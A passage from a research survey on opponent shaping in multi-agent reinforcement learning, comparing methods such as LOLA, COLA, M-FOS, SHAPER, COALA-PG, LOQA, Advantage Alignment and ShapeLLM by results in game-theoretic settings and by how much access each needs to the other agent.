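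Researchers had suspected that inconsistency was what drove LOLA away from good equilibria. Willi and colleagues proved that it is not the cause, or at least not the only one, since consistent updates can fail to preserve the tandem's equilibria too. Their formula for the linear solutions allows a comparison at a look-ahead rate of 0.1:

| Update used by both riders | x + y at rest | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
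| Naive, policy prediction or SOS | 1 | 0 |
| Consistent updates | 1.17 | 0.20 |
| LOLA as published | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| Exact LOLA | 1.31 | 0.41 |
| LOLA with the anticipation term | 1.33 | 0.44 |

(The equations have a second linear solution, but riders who used it would move away from its resting point.) Consistency removes about half of exact LOLA's excess loss. A likely reason for the rest is the timing problem that Letcher and colleagues raised. Each rider still computes its update as if a change made now could affect the step the other is taking at the same moment.

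In a simple zero-sum game with losses xy and −xy, LOLA and SOS diverge at any look-ahead rate above 1, while the linear consistent update converges at every rate. In the prisoner's dilemma at a look-ahead rate of 1, COLA pairs learned a noisy strategy similar to tit-for-tat and came close to the best total payoff. Willi and colleagues also tried an ultimatum game, where one player proposes to split $10 either 5–5 or 8–2 and the other can refuse the unfair split, leaving both with nothing. Only COLA reliably reached the fair split at a high look-ahead rate, though every method reached the unfair one at low rates.

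COLA still needs the peer's true parameters and losses. Like LOLA, it also assumes how the peer learns, but it assumes a different rule. When the peer is a naive learner, LOLA's assumption is correct and COLA's is wrong.

### Mixed pairings in the prisoner's dilemma

Foerster and colleagues paired different learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with exact gradients and true parameters. The entries are the average return per round of the learner named in the row:

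| Learner | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 | not reported |

In this game, too, LOLA is a better choice than naive learning, whether the other agent uses LOLA or learns naively. Two LOLA agents each wrongly assume that the other is a naive learner, but here they do far better than two naive learners. In the tandem game, the same mistake leaves them worse off than naive learners. A naive learner also gains when a LOLA agent shapes its learning, though less than the LOLA agent does.

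Agents with a more accurate assumption did not reliably earn more. Against a naive peer, LOLA's assumption is right, and it earned 0.18 more a round than second-order LOLA. But second-order LOLA earned 0.13 less against a LOLA peer than a second LOLA agent would have, even though its assumption was the right one. It forecasts only the peer's next step, and the favour game showed that a correct one-step forecast can be a poor guide to long-run influence.

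Foerster and colleagues take these results as a sign that LOLA does not lead to an arms race of ever higher orders. This is thin evidence for such a general conclusion, since it comes from one game, one step size and one extra order.

"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" also reports a round-robin tournament in which each pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. The other entrants included two kinds of Q-learner, a policy hill-climber and WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast"), which changes its learning rate depending on whether it is winning. None of these learns by the exact gradient step that LOLA predicts. LOLA still had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma, so its assumption can be useful even when it isn't exactly right. In matching pennies it finished near the middle.

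These entrants all tried to improve their own play, and none had been built to exploit LOLA. Foerster and colleagues warn that an adversary could search globally for ways to exploit a LOLA learner instead of following gradients. They expect such strategies to exist unless LOLA is itself an equilibrium among learning rules, and they did not prove that it is.

### Measuring the peer's learning steps

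A learner can watch how the peer's behaviour changes instead of deriving the peer's step from assumptions. In the favour game with a true learning rate of 0.03, agent 2 lowers y by 0.012 when x is 0.2 and by 0.003 when x is 0.3, so the step rises by 0.09 per unit of x. Multiplying this by 2.8, the value of a unit of y to agent 1, gives the correct shaping term of 0.25. Agent 1 can calculate this without knowing agent 2's learning rate or what a favour is worth to agent 2.

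Agent 1 sees only whether agent 2 offers each favour, so it has to estimate y from noisy observations before and after each of the two steps. To measure the difference of 0.009 with a standard error of 0.003, it needs about 110,000 observed choices for each of the four estimates. If agent 1 compares x = 0 with x = 1 instead, the difference is ten times larger and about 1,100 choices per estimate are enough, but agent 1 has to play two extreme policies.

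Rădulescu, Verstraeten and colleagues (2020), in *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, turned this idea into an algorithm for peers with unknown aims. In their games, each outcome gives a player several payoffs, such as a price and a delivery time. Everyone knows the payoffs, but how a player weighs them is private, so a learner cannot work out which way its peer will want to move. The method has four steps:

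1. Estimate the peer's policy from how often it chose each action in the last 100 interactions, during which neither policy changes.
2. Subtract the previous estimate and divide by an assumed learning rate, which gives an estimate of the peer's gradient.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to the last 50 such estimates, with both agents' policy parameters as inputs. A Gaussian process is a regression method that assumes nearby inputs give similar outputs, and it can work with few data.
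4. Use its average prediction, multiplied by the assumed rate, as the peer's next step, and improve the learner's policy against the result.

Gradients can pass through the learned dynamics because the predicted step is a smooth function of the learner's own parameters. The learner's objective depends on those parameters both directly and through the predicted step, so its gradient includes a shaping term. An error in the assumed rate does little harm, because step 2 divides by the rate and step 4 multiplies by it. Since the method measures changes in behaviour, it also avoids much of the encoding problem that led to POLA. Some of that problem remains if the peer is a neural network, because two networks that behave identically now may behave differently after their next update.

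The data are also scarce and noisy. An estimate from 100 actions of a probability near one half has a standard error of 0.05. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than the change from many single learning steps. The Gaussian process has only 50 examples over which to average out this noise. It also has to separate the learner's influence from the peer's own drift, which it can do only if the learner's policy varied enough over those 50 updates.

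Rădulescu and colleagues tested the method in five two-player games with two or three actions each, over 30 trials of 3,000 episodes. A version of LOLA given the peer's true parameters and utility function reached Nash equilibria about 98–99% of the time in the three games that had them. The version with Gaussian processes behaved very similarly. In the two games without a Nash equilibrium, it settled on compromises close to correlated equilibria, which players normally reach by following a shared signal.

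These results show that the fitted steps were good enough to replace the true ones, but they are weaker evidence that forecasting the steps was worthwhile. In the actor-critic versions, two agents with Gaussian processes behaved just like two agents that modelled only each other's current policies, and forecasting did better in only one of the games. Looking further ahead brought no consistent advantage either. The games also have no states, so a policy is only a few numbers. Fitting a Gaussian process to the thousands of weights of a recurrent network would take far more data than the peer's learning provides.

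A learner could instead try to infer the peer's utility function and compute the steps from that. Rădulescu and colleagues describe earlier work by Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit in which every observed choice rules out the utilities under which another option would have been better. This suits an agent that already chooses well according to its own utility function. A peer that is still learning makes choices it will later abandon, so inferring its utilities from them would mislead the learner about the peer's aims. Shaping methods have often avoided this inference problem. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024), for example, still assumes white-box access to the peer's learning algorithm, rewards and gradients.

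### Forecasting a peer's learning without steering it

A recurrent network can learn the peer's learning process from examples, without assuming its form. *Learning to Model Opponent Learning (Student Abstract)* (Davies, Tian and Wang, 2020) presents one such method, LeMOL. One network summarises each episode. A second network reads the summaries in order and updates a running description of the peer, so its update rule comes to imitate the peer's learning. A third part predicts the peer's next action from this description and the episode so far. The model is trained by maximum likelihood on the peer's actions.

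LeMOL feeds the peer's predicted action into the learner's policy and, when training is decentralised, into its critic. It uses only the most likely action, and gradients cannot pass through that selection. The policy gradient runs only through the learner's own action. LeMOL can therefore prepare for changes in the peer's behaviour, but it never computes how to influence them.

In 15 runs of Keep-Away, where a defender tries to keep an attacker from a goal that only the attacker can identify, Davies and colleagues tested a model that tracks how the attacker learns. Its predictions were more accurate and more stable than those of a model that did not track learning. A defender using the model, without access to the attacker's policy, performed about as well as one trained by centralised MADDPG. When an untrained model replaced the fitted one, decentralised training was unstable and the defender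 played poorly.

To train its opponent model, LeMOL needs several complete records of the peer learning from scratch, each about 61,000 episodes long. Designers can collect these from their own practice partner because they can restart it as often as they like. But an independently owned peer usually learns only once, and by the time a learner had recorded the whole process, little of the peer's learning would be left to forecast.

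*Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, by Yu, Jiang and colleagues, describes a method (MBOM) that needs no such records of the peer it meets, because it simulates how the peer might improve. MBOM first trains a policy against a range of practice opponents, along with a model of the environment and a basic model of the opponent's actions. During play, it simulates many random continuations for each action the peer could take and finds the action that would serve the peer best. It then adjusts a copy of the basic model towards these best responses to get a level-1 model, and repeats the process for higher levels. It uses Bayes' rule to weight the levels by how well each has predicted the peer's recent actions. A peer that isn't learning should match the basic model, while one that anticipates the learner should match a higher level.

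One test was a football task in which the learner kept goal against a shooter. The shooter had a fixed policy, kept learning by PPO, or also modelled the goalkeeper. These are win rates in per cent, averaged over 30 opponents of each type and five training runs:

| Goalkeeper | Fixed shooter | Learning shooter | Shooter that models the goalkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 40.6 | 21.5 | 25.8 |
| LOLA-DiCE | 33.0 | 25.2 | 18.4 |
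| Meta-MAPG | 44.4 | 36.6 | 31.1 |
| MBOM, basic opponent model only | 59.4 | 48.8 | 55.7 |
| MBOM | 59.5 | 51.3 | 64.2 |
| MBOM, given the true actions | 59.8 | 52.0 | 67.5 |

LOLA-DiCE did better than plain PPO only against the shooter that was a gradient learner, as one would expect if assuming the wrong learning rule hurts performance. This pattern did not hold in the other main test, an asymmetric zero-sum game called Triangle Game, where LOLA-DiCE did worse than PPO against all three types of opponent.

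MBOM had most of its lead over the other methods with the basic model alone. The imagined levels added nothing against fixed shooters, 2.5 points against learning shooters and 8.5 points against shooters that modelled the goalkeeper. The 8.5-point gain came with only a small improvement in prediction, as divergence fell from 7.36 to 7.04.

As in LeMOL, no gradient passes through the imagined learning, because MBOM finds the peer's best responses by search and gives its policy only a predicted action. This search requires the peer's reward. In a zero-sum game that is the learner's reward with the sign reversed, and in a fully cooperative game the two rewards are the same. For other games, including the social dilemmas that shaping is meant for, Yu and colleagues assume the learner can see the peer's reward while collecting training data. In their one Coin Game experiment, both agents maximised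 the sum of their rewards, which removed the conflict of interest. MBOM scored 8.2 and PPO 7.9, a difference well within the reported variation.

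## Methods that avoid the other agent's parameters, and what they still need

A learner can influence how a peer learns without reading the peer's parameters or fitting a surrogate. It can train with many peers as they learn and find by trial and error which behaviour changes them to its advantage. Alternatively, it can assume that peers come to favour whatever earns them more reward, and use their rewards to predict how they will respond. Researchers describe several of these methods as model-free, but a method that doesn't model the peer can still use the peer's parameters or rewards during training.

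### Learning to shape by trial

In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) treat a peer's whole learning run as one long game, the meta-game, in which each step is a full episode of the ordinary game. Their agent, M-FOS, chooses a policy for the next episode, both agents play, and the peer updates its policy by whatever rule it uses. M-FOS maximises its total return over all the episodes (100 in the prisoner's dilemma). If generosity in one episode makes the peer more cooperative later, the later returns include the benefit. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can therefore find such a strategy without differentiating through the peer's update.

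M-FOS's inputs depend on the game. In the Coin Game, it receives only the play from the last episode. In games with a small payoff table, such as the prisoner's dilemma, it takes the policy parameters that the peer used in the last episode. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes both versions and notes that past play can replace the parameters where it represents the policies well enough. M-FOS's best-known results come from the version that uses parameters, but that version does not receive the peer's rewards or learning rule.

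Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 per round and the learner averaged −2.14. LOLA had a perfect model of the learner's update but averaged only −1.30, while the learner averaged −1.52. Lu and colleagues suggest that LOLA did worse because it looks only one update ahead.

M-FOS also rediscovered zero-determinant extortion, a family of policies that Press and Dyson described in 2012. An extortionist's gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple of its peer's gain. To gain twice as much as the peer, it can cooperate with probability 0.8 after the peer cooperates and never after the peer defects. If the peer always cooperates, it gets −1.4 a round and the extortionist gets −0.8, which are 0.6 and 1.2 more than each would get from mutual defection. The peer still does best by cooperating, because the extortionist's reciprocity of 0.8 exceeds the threshold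 of one half. As the multiple grows, reciprocity falls towards one half, where the peer stops gaining from cooperation.

M-FOS learned roughly this kind of policy against a peer that always played the best response to M-FOS's next policy. It did even better against the naive learner, by switching between extortion and defection faster than the learner could adapt through gradient steps. This kept the learner's score below −2, the least a player can earn by always defecting.

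M-FOS's result against LOLA depends on how M-FOS was optimised. With a genetic algorithm, M-FOS averaged −0.73 and LOLA −2.09. With PPO, their averages were nearly equal, at −1.03 and −1.02. The paper's main results are from the better of the two optimisers for each pairing.

Two M-FOS agents earned −1.01 each, close to the score for full cooperation. Because training such a pair from scratch is unstable, Lu and colleagues first paired each agent with naive learners, then gradually replaced those learners with other M-FOS agents.

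### One network with a longer memory

In the Coin Game, M-FOS uses one network to play and another to adjust that network's behaviour between episodes. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the two with a single recurrent network called SHAPER. Its memory carries over from one episode to the next and resets only when a new agent starts learning against it. SHAPER uses its memory within an episode to retaliate and its memory across episodes to track how the other agent is changing.

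SHAPER has no access to the peer's parameters or rewards. Khan and colleagues trained it with evolution strategies, which try many slightly altered copies of a network and move its weights towards the copies that had the highest returns. This method needs only the total return from each learning run.

In one test of what the longer memory adds, the peer stopped learning after two episodes, which had never happened in training. SHAPER switched to exploiting the frozen policy and averaged −0.8 a round in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with −1.25 for a version whose memory reset after every episode.

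Khan and colleagues also used a grid-world prisoner's dilemma in which players collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens. When two players meet, each player's mix of tokens sets its odds of cooperating. SHAPER earned 22.4 per episode and its naive peer 21.5, while two naive learners earned 5.6 each. M-FOS, also trained with evolution strategies, earned 15.5 and its peer 23.9. SHAPER achieved its score partly by limiting which tokens its peer could collect. Early in the peer's learning, SHAPER picked up nearly all the tokens, especially the "defect" ones, so the peer mostly found "cooperate" tokens and learned that these brought reward.

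The agents trained only with naive learners, and their strategies transferred unevenly to other partners. In the token game, two SHAPER agents playing each other earned about 16.5 each, as did two M-FOS agents. When SHAPER played M-FOS, they earned only 7.3 and 5.1.

The same paper gives a reason to discount results from the Coin Game. Good Shepherd, an earlier method whose agent has no memory, scored 5.4 there, compared with 4.6 for SHAPER. Memory matters little in that game because the positions of players and coins often show who has just defected. A practised agent can also take every coin before a beginner reaches one, which stops the beginner from learning.

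### Learning-aware policy gradients

Evolution strategies learn only from the total return of a whole run. Meulemans and colleagues derived COALA-PG, a policy gradient that instead credits individual actions. It needs no second derivatives, because the learner's actions affect the peer's update through the data the peer learns from. The learner therefore also credits its earlier actions with returns from later episodes.

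The difficulty is that peers usually learn from a batch of games. Suppose the peer averages its update over B parallel games. One action by the learner then has only about 1/B of the influence on the update, but the updated peer plays in all B games afterwards. COALA-PG multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by

(1/B) · [remaining return in this game's current episode] + (1/B) · Σ [returns from later episodes in all B games]

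and adds up the results over actions and games. The M-FOS update leaves out the first factor of 1/B. With 16 games, which Meulemans and colleagues used in the prisoner's dilemma, it therefore gives the current episode 16 times too much weight relative to later ones, and the learner mostly ignores its influence on the peer.

In the COALA-PG experiments, the learner faced naive learners three quarters of the time and other learning-aware agents the rest, without being told which. COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners, while agents trained with the M-FOS update ended up defecting against each other. When COALA-PG and M-FOS agents trained together, their rewards per round were 0.850 and 0.853 respectively, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation.

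The agents had to train with both naive learners and each other. Practice against naive learners teaches an agent to extort, because it can observe how its behaviour changes theirs. When two extortionists meet, each faces a partner with reciprocity above one half, so each gains by cooperating more. Without naive learners in the group, the agents never escaped mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues found a similar balance in LOLA, where pairs of agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but tried to extort each other when they looked 20 steps ahead.

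COALA-PG does not use the peer's parameters, rewards or learning rule, but it needs many peers that start learning from scratch. In the prisoner's dilemma with naive learners only, training ran for 3,000 iterations with 128 peers in each, for a total of 384,000 learning runs and about 1.2 billion moves by peers.

The designer's control over practice partners also mattered in CleanUp-lite, where two agents eat apples that grow only if one of them cleans a river. In the mixed group, naive learners would have learned too slowly from scratch, so Meulemans and colleagues started them as copies of the learning-aware agents. COALA-PG agents earned more there and shared the cleaning more fairly than agents trained with the other methods.

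### Cooperation from varied partners

These methods still separate naive learners, which update often, from shapers, which update rarely. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed this separation in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* by training networks that read the whole record of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a randomly drawn memory-one policy, and had to work out from play alone whom it faced.

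Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other, in ten runs with each of two learning algorithms. The explanation has three steps, each of which Weis and colleagues tested separately:

1. Random partners reward an agent for identifying its partner's policy and adapting to it within the episode.
2. An agent that adapts can be extorted. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of an adaptive one learned to take most of the gains.
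3. When two extortionists trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within episodes and then through changes to their weights.

Weis and colleagues found that giving agents more access to information about their partners made the outcome worse. When agents received the parameters of each memory-one partner and a label for each learning partner, the learning agents ended in mutual defection. They no longer had to infer anything during play, so they did not develop the adaptability that makes mutual shaping possible. Training only with other learning agents also led to defection.

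Of the two algorithms, A2C is a standard model-free method. Predictive Policy Improvement trains a network to predict how an episode will continue, then simulates continuations to compare actions. Because the network must predict the peer's behaviour, it contains an implicit peer model, but no gradient passes through the peer's simulated responses. Neither algorithm receives the peer's rewards, and the random partners' parameters are used only to generate their play. The result so far covers only the prisoner's dilemma, where sampling memory-one policies uniformly at random is an easy way to get varied partners. In a larger game, random policies would mostly be incompetent, and a designer would have to build a useful range of partners.

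### Shaping through the peer's action values

Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, avoid long learning runs by making an assumption about how peers choose. A peer's action value Q₂(s, b) is the return it can expect after taking action b in situation s. LOQA assumes that the peer takes the action with probability

π̂₂(b | s) = exp(Q₂(s, b)) / Σ exp(Q₂(s, b′))

where the sum runs over all the actions b′ available to the peer. The learner's policy affects these values. If it cooperates after the peer cooperates, cooperation becomes worth more to the peer, and the formula predicts more of it.

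In LOQA, the learner estimates Q₂ from the rewards the peer received after each action, and uses DiCE to differentiate the estimate with respect to its own policy. It then adds the gradient of log π̂₂ to the gradient of its own log-probabilities. LOQA never simulates an update to the peer's parameters, so it needs no second derivatives and no guess at the peer's encoding or learning rate.

The assumption fixes how sharply the peer responds to differences in reward. If cooperating is worth 1 point more to the peer than defecting, the formula gives a 0.73 probability of cooperation. Doubling all the peer's rewards raises this to 0.88, although the peer's best action is the same. A real peer may respond more or less sharply, and the formula has no parameter to adjust for this. The formula also applies only to games with a finite number of actions.

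In the published experiments, LOQA used the peer's actual action-value function. Aghajohari and colleagues trained a single agent against itself and its past versions, so the function was available. They note that the learner could use its own estimate instead, but it would still need the peer's rewards to compute that estimate.

On the 3×3 Coin Game, LOQA pairs scored about 0.3 per step, compared with 0.35 for agents that always cooperate. Against an agent that always defects, LOQA scored −0.05 and POLA −0.03. LOQA's advantage appeared on larger grids, where retaliation takes more moves. The strictest standard in the paper required agents to cooperate with each other and to resist an agent that always defects. All three LOQA runs met it on every grid up to 6×6, and two of the three met it at 7×7. No POLA or M-FOS run met it beyond 3×3.

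### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced shaping to a change in one quantity of an ordinary policy gradient. That quantity is the advantage, or how much better an action was than average. Let A₁(t) and A₂(t) be the advantages to the learner and the peer of what both did at time t. The learner replaces its own advantage with

A₁*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · [Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} A₁(k)] · A₂(t)

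where β sets the strength of shaping. With several peers, the learner adds one such term for each.

The bracket measures how well the learner has recently done from the interaction. Suppose it equals 2, βγ is 0.5, and the learner is considering a favour with an advantage of −0.5 to itself and +0.8 to the peer. The modified advantage is −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 0.8 = +0.3, so the learner becomes more likely to do the favour. If the bracket is −2, the modified advantage is −1.3, and the learner becomes less likely to do it. The learner therefore rewards a peer that has recently treated it well and punishes one that has treated it badly. This shapes the peer because these later rewards and punishments change the value of the peer's earlier actions.

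According to its abstract, the Advantage Alignment paper proves that existing shaping methods perform Advantage Alignment implicitly. The method also extends to continuous actions, which LOQA cannot handle. But its formula includes the peer's advantage, A₂(t), so the learner needs the peer's rewards and an estimate of the peer's expected return.

Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulation of companies and investors under climate risk. They found that with the original settings even extreme incentives for green investment barely changed the outcome, so the simulation was not much of a dilemma. They therefore multiplied the effect of mitigation spending by 70. In this version, Advantage Alignment agents ended with more total wealth than PPO agents, with or without added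 green incentives. The update uses every agent's rewards, which the simulation provides but separate firms would not normally share in such detail.

### Shaping between language-model agents

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted trial-based shaping to language models in a method called ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and each move was a single token. The naive player updated its weights by PPO after every 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes, and its prompt contained the last round and a running count of past outcomes. It had no access to the naive player's weights or rewards.

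These are the average rewards per round after training:

| Game | Two naive players | Shaper | Shaper's naive peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper's rewards changed | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In Chicken, each player can swerve or drive straight, and a collision is the worst outcome for both. The shaper drove straight early in training until the peer learned to swerve. In Stag Hunt, 90% of naive pairs ended up hunting hares, while pairs with a shaper consistently hunted stags.

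In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper defected while making its peer cooperate almost unconditionally. The peer earned 0.10 a round, although always defecting would have earned it at least 1 a round. This may be because the peer had almost stopped trying defection, so it had no experience from which to learn that defecting earned more. The shaper learned mutual cooperation only when Garcia Segura and colleagues changed its rewards so that mutual cooperation earned it the most.

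The shaper succeeded equally well with peers that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. But the evaluation paired each shaper with the peer it had trained alongside, so the scores do not measure how well it would do with a peer it had not trained with. The players also did not communicate with each other, and communication could make shaping easier or harder.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) aims for cooperation that greedy partners cannot exploit. Ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning made the language models greedy, while Advantage Alignment produced agents that reciprocated and resisted exploitation. They resisted it because of the same bracket as before, which makes the extra term push an agent away from actions that help its partner if the agent has recently done badly from the interaction. Training again used the partner's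 advantages, which are available when one designer trains both models. ShapeLLM needs less information about the partner, but its objective does not discourage exploitation.

### Making policies readable

Another approach is to show agents each other's policies in a form they can use. Lin and colleagues argue in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that a neural network's weights are a poor form because they are numerous and opaque, and different weights can encode the same policy. They represent policies as source code instead. A language model reads another agent's code and writes a program to respond to it.

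The idea comes from program equilibrium, which Tennenholtz proposed in 2004. Players submit programs that can read each other before they act. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, neither gains by submitting a different one, but one extra space in the code would end the cooperation.

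FairBot is less fragile. It cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, and Löb's theorem resolves this circularity. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The FairBots can prove this conditional, and by Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Both FairBots therefore find a proof and cooperate.

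No general procedure can prove how an arbitrary program will behave, so Lin and colleagues use a language model to interpret the other agent's code approximately. Their algorithm, Programmatic Iterated Best Response, holds that code fixed while the model drafts a program in response. It runs the draft and gives the model the payoffs and software test results as written feedback for the next draft. The agents take turns updating their programs this way.

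The method solved several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. The agents' interests largely agree in such games, so these results do not show that readable code would sustain cooperation where each agent has an incentive to defect. Lin and colleagues credit *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, with first using language models to read programs this way.

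Readable policies need more disclosure than any other method here. The owner has to publish the code, and other agents need some assurance that the published program is the one that will run. A language model can also misread code, especially if the owner wrote it to mislead. In return for the disclosure, the owner can make promises that other agents can check.

### The access that remains

Every method except readable policies needs to observe the peer's actions. The table lists the other kinds of access used in the published experiments.

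| Method | Peer's parameters | Free queries to its policy | Peer's rewards | Peer's learning rule | Simulator or practice runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, matrix games | Yes | Yes, from the parameters | No | Learned from practice peers | Many learning runs |
| M-FOS, Coin Game | No | No | No | Learned from practice peers | Many learning runs |
| SHAPER | No | No | No | Learned from practice peers | Many learning runs |
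| COALA-PG | No | No | No | Learned from practice peers | Many learning runs |
| In-context inference | No | No | No | Not needed | Many episodes with varied partners |
| LOQA | No | Indirectly, from its action values | Yes | Replaced by an assumption about action values | Many episodes |
| Advantage Alignment | No | No | Yes, as advantages | Replaced by an assumption about action values | Many episodes |
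| ShapeLLM | No | No | No | Learned from the peer itself | Repeated updates by the peer |
| Readable policies | Yes, as source code | Yes, by running the code | No | Not needed | Trial runs of each draft |

"No" in the table refers only to what the learner's update uses. SHAPER and COALA-PG still train against practice peers whose networks, rewards and learning rules were chosen by the designers. These choices become built-in assumptions when the agent meets an unfamiliar one, much like the look-ahead rate in LOLA, except that they don't appear in a formula.

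### Fitted models or trials

A fitted model is useful because the learner can use its gradient to find directly which changes to its own policy will increase its return through their effect on the peer. A trial-based learner has to infer this from noisy returns that arrive many episodes later. Meulemans and colleagues agree that an accurate model of the peer and its learning algorithm can provide detailed gradient information, but add that this detail can do harm when the model is wrong.

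A good model should also need less data, but the evidence for this is indirect. LOLA with a fitted model did well on very little data in Lee and colleagues' tournament, whereas POLA used 20 million moves between updates in its successful runs with fitted models. COALA-PG's entire training used 1.2 billion moves, enough for about 61 POLA updates at that rate.

In trials, the learner experiences what its peers actually do, so errors in a surrogate's gradients or encoding cannot mislead it. It can also discover strategies that unfold over dozens of updates, as M-FOS did to exploit a naive learner. But trials require practice partners that can restart their learning repeatedly. The poor scores when SHAPER and M-FOS play each other suggest that training with these partners can also bias the agent.

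Few comparisons put methods on equal terms. The fairest is between COALA-PG and the M-FOS update, because Meulemans and colleagues gave both the same network, amount of training and hyperparameter search. The comparison isolates how each method treats batches, but it does not test M-FOS's original pair of networks. Khan and colleagues' comparison of SHAPER with M-FOS is also nearly equal, since both methods were trained with evolution strategies against the same kind of peer.

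Aghajohari and colleagues ran LOQA, POLA and M-FOS on identical hardware and measured elapsed time. Wherever LOQA and another method reached the same performance standard, LOQA reached it at least ten times faster. This is a fair test of computing time but a weaker test of what each method can achieve, because POLA and M-FOS kept their published settings on every grid, while LOQA used a batch four times larger than in its main 3×3 experiments. The researchers also chose the strictest standard in view of LOQA's higher scores.

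M-FOS's victory over LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma was less equal, because M-FOS had practised against the same type of opponent over many earlier learning runs, while LOLA started each match with no experience. Meulemans and colleagues chose not to run a similar match between COALA-PG and LOLA for this reason. COALA-PG would have learned to extort a series of new LOLA learners, while LOLA could not have observed COALA-PG's updates. None of these experiments compares a fitted-model learner with a trial-based learner on the same unfamiliar peers after the same number of interactions.
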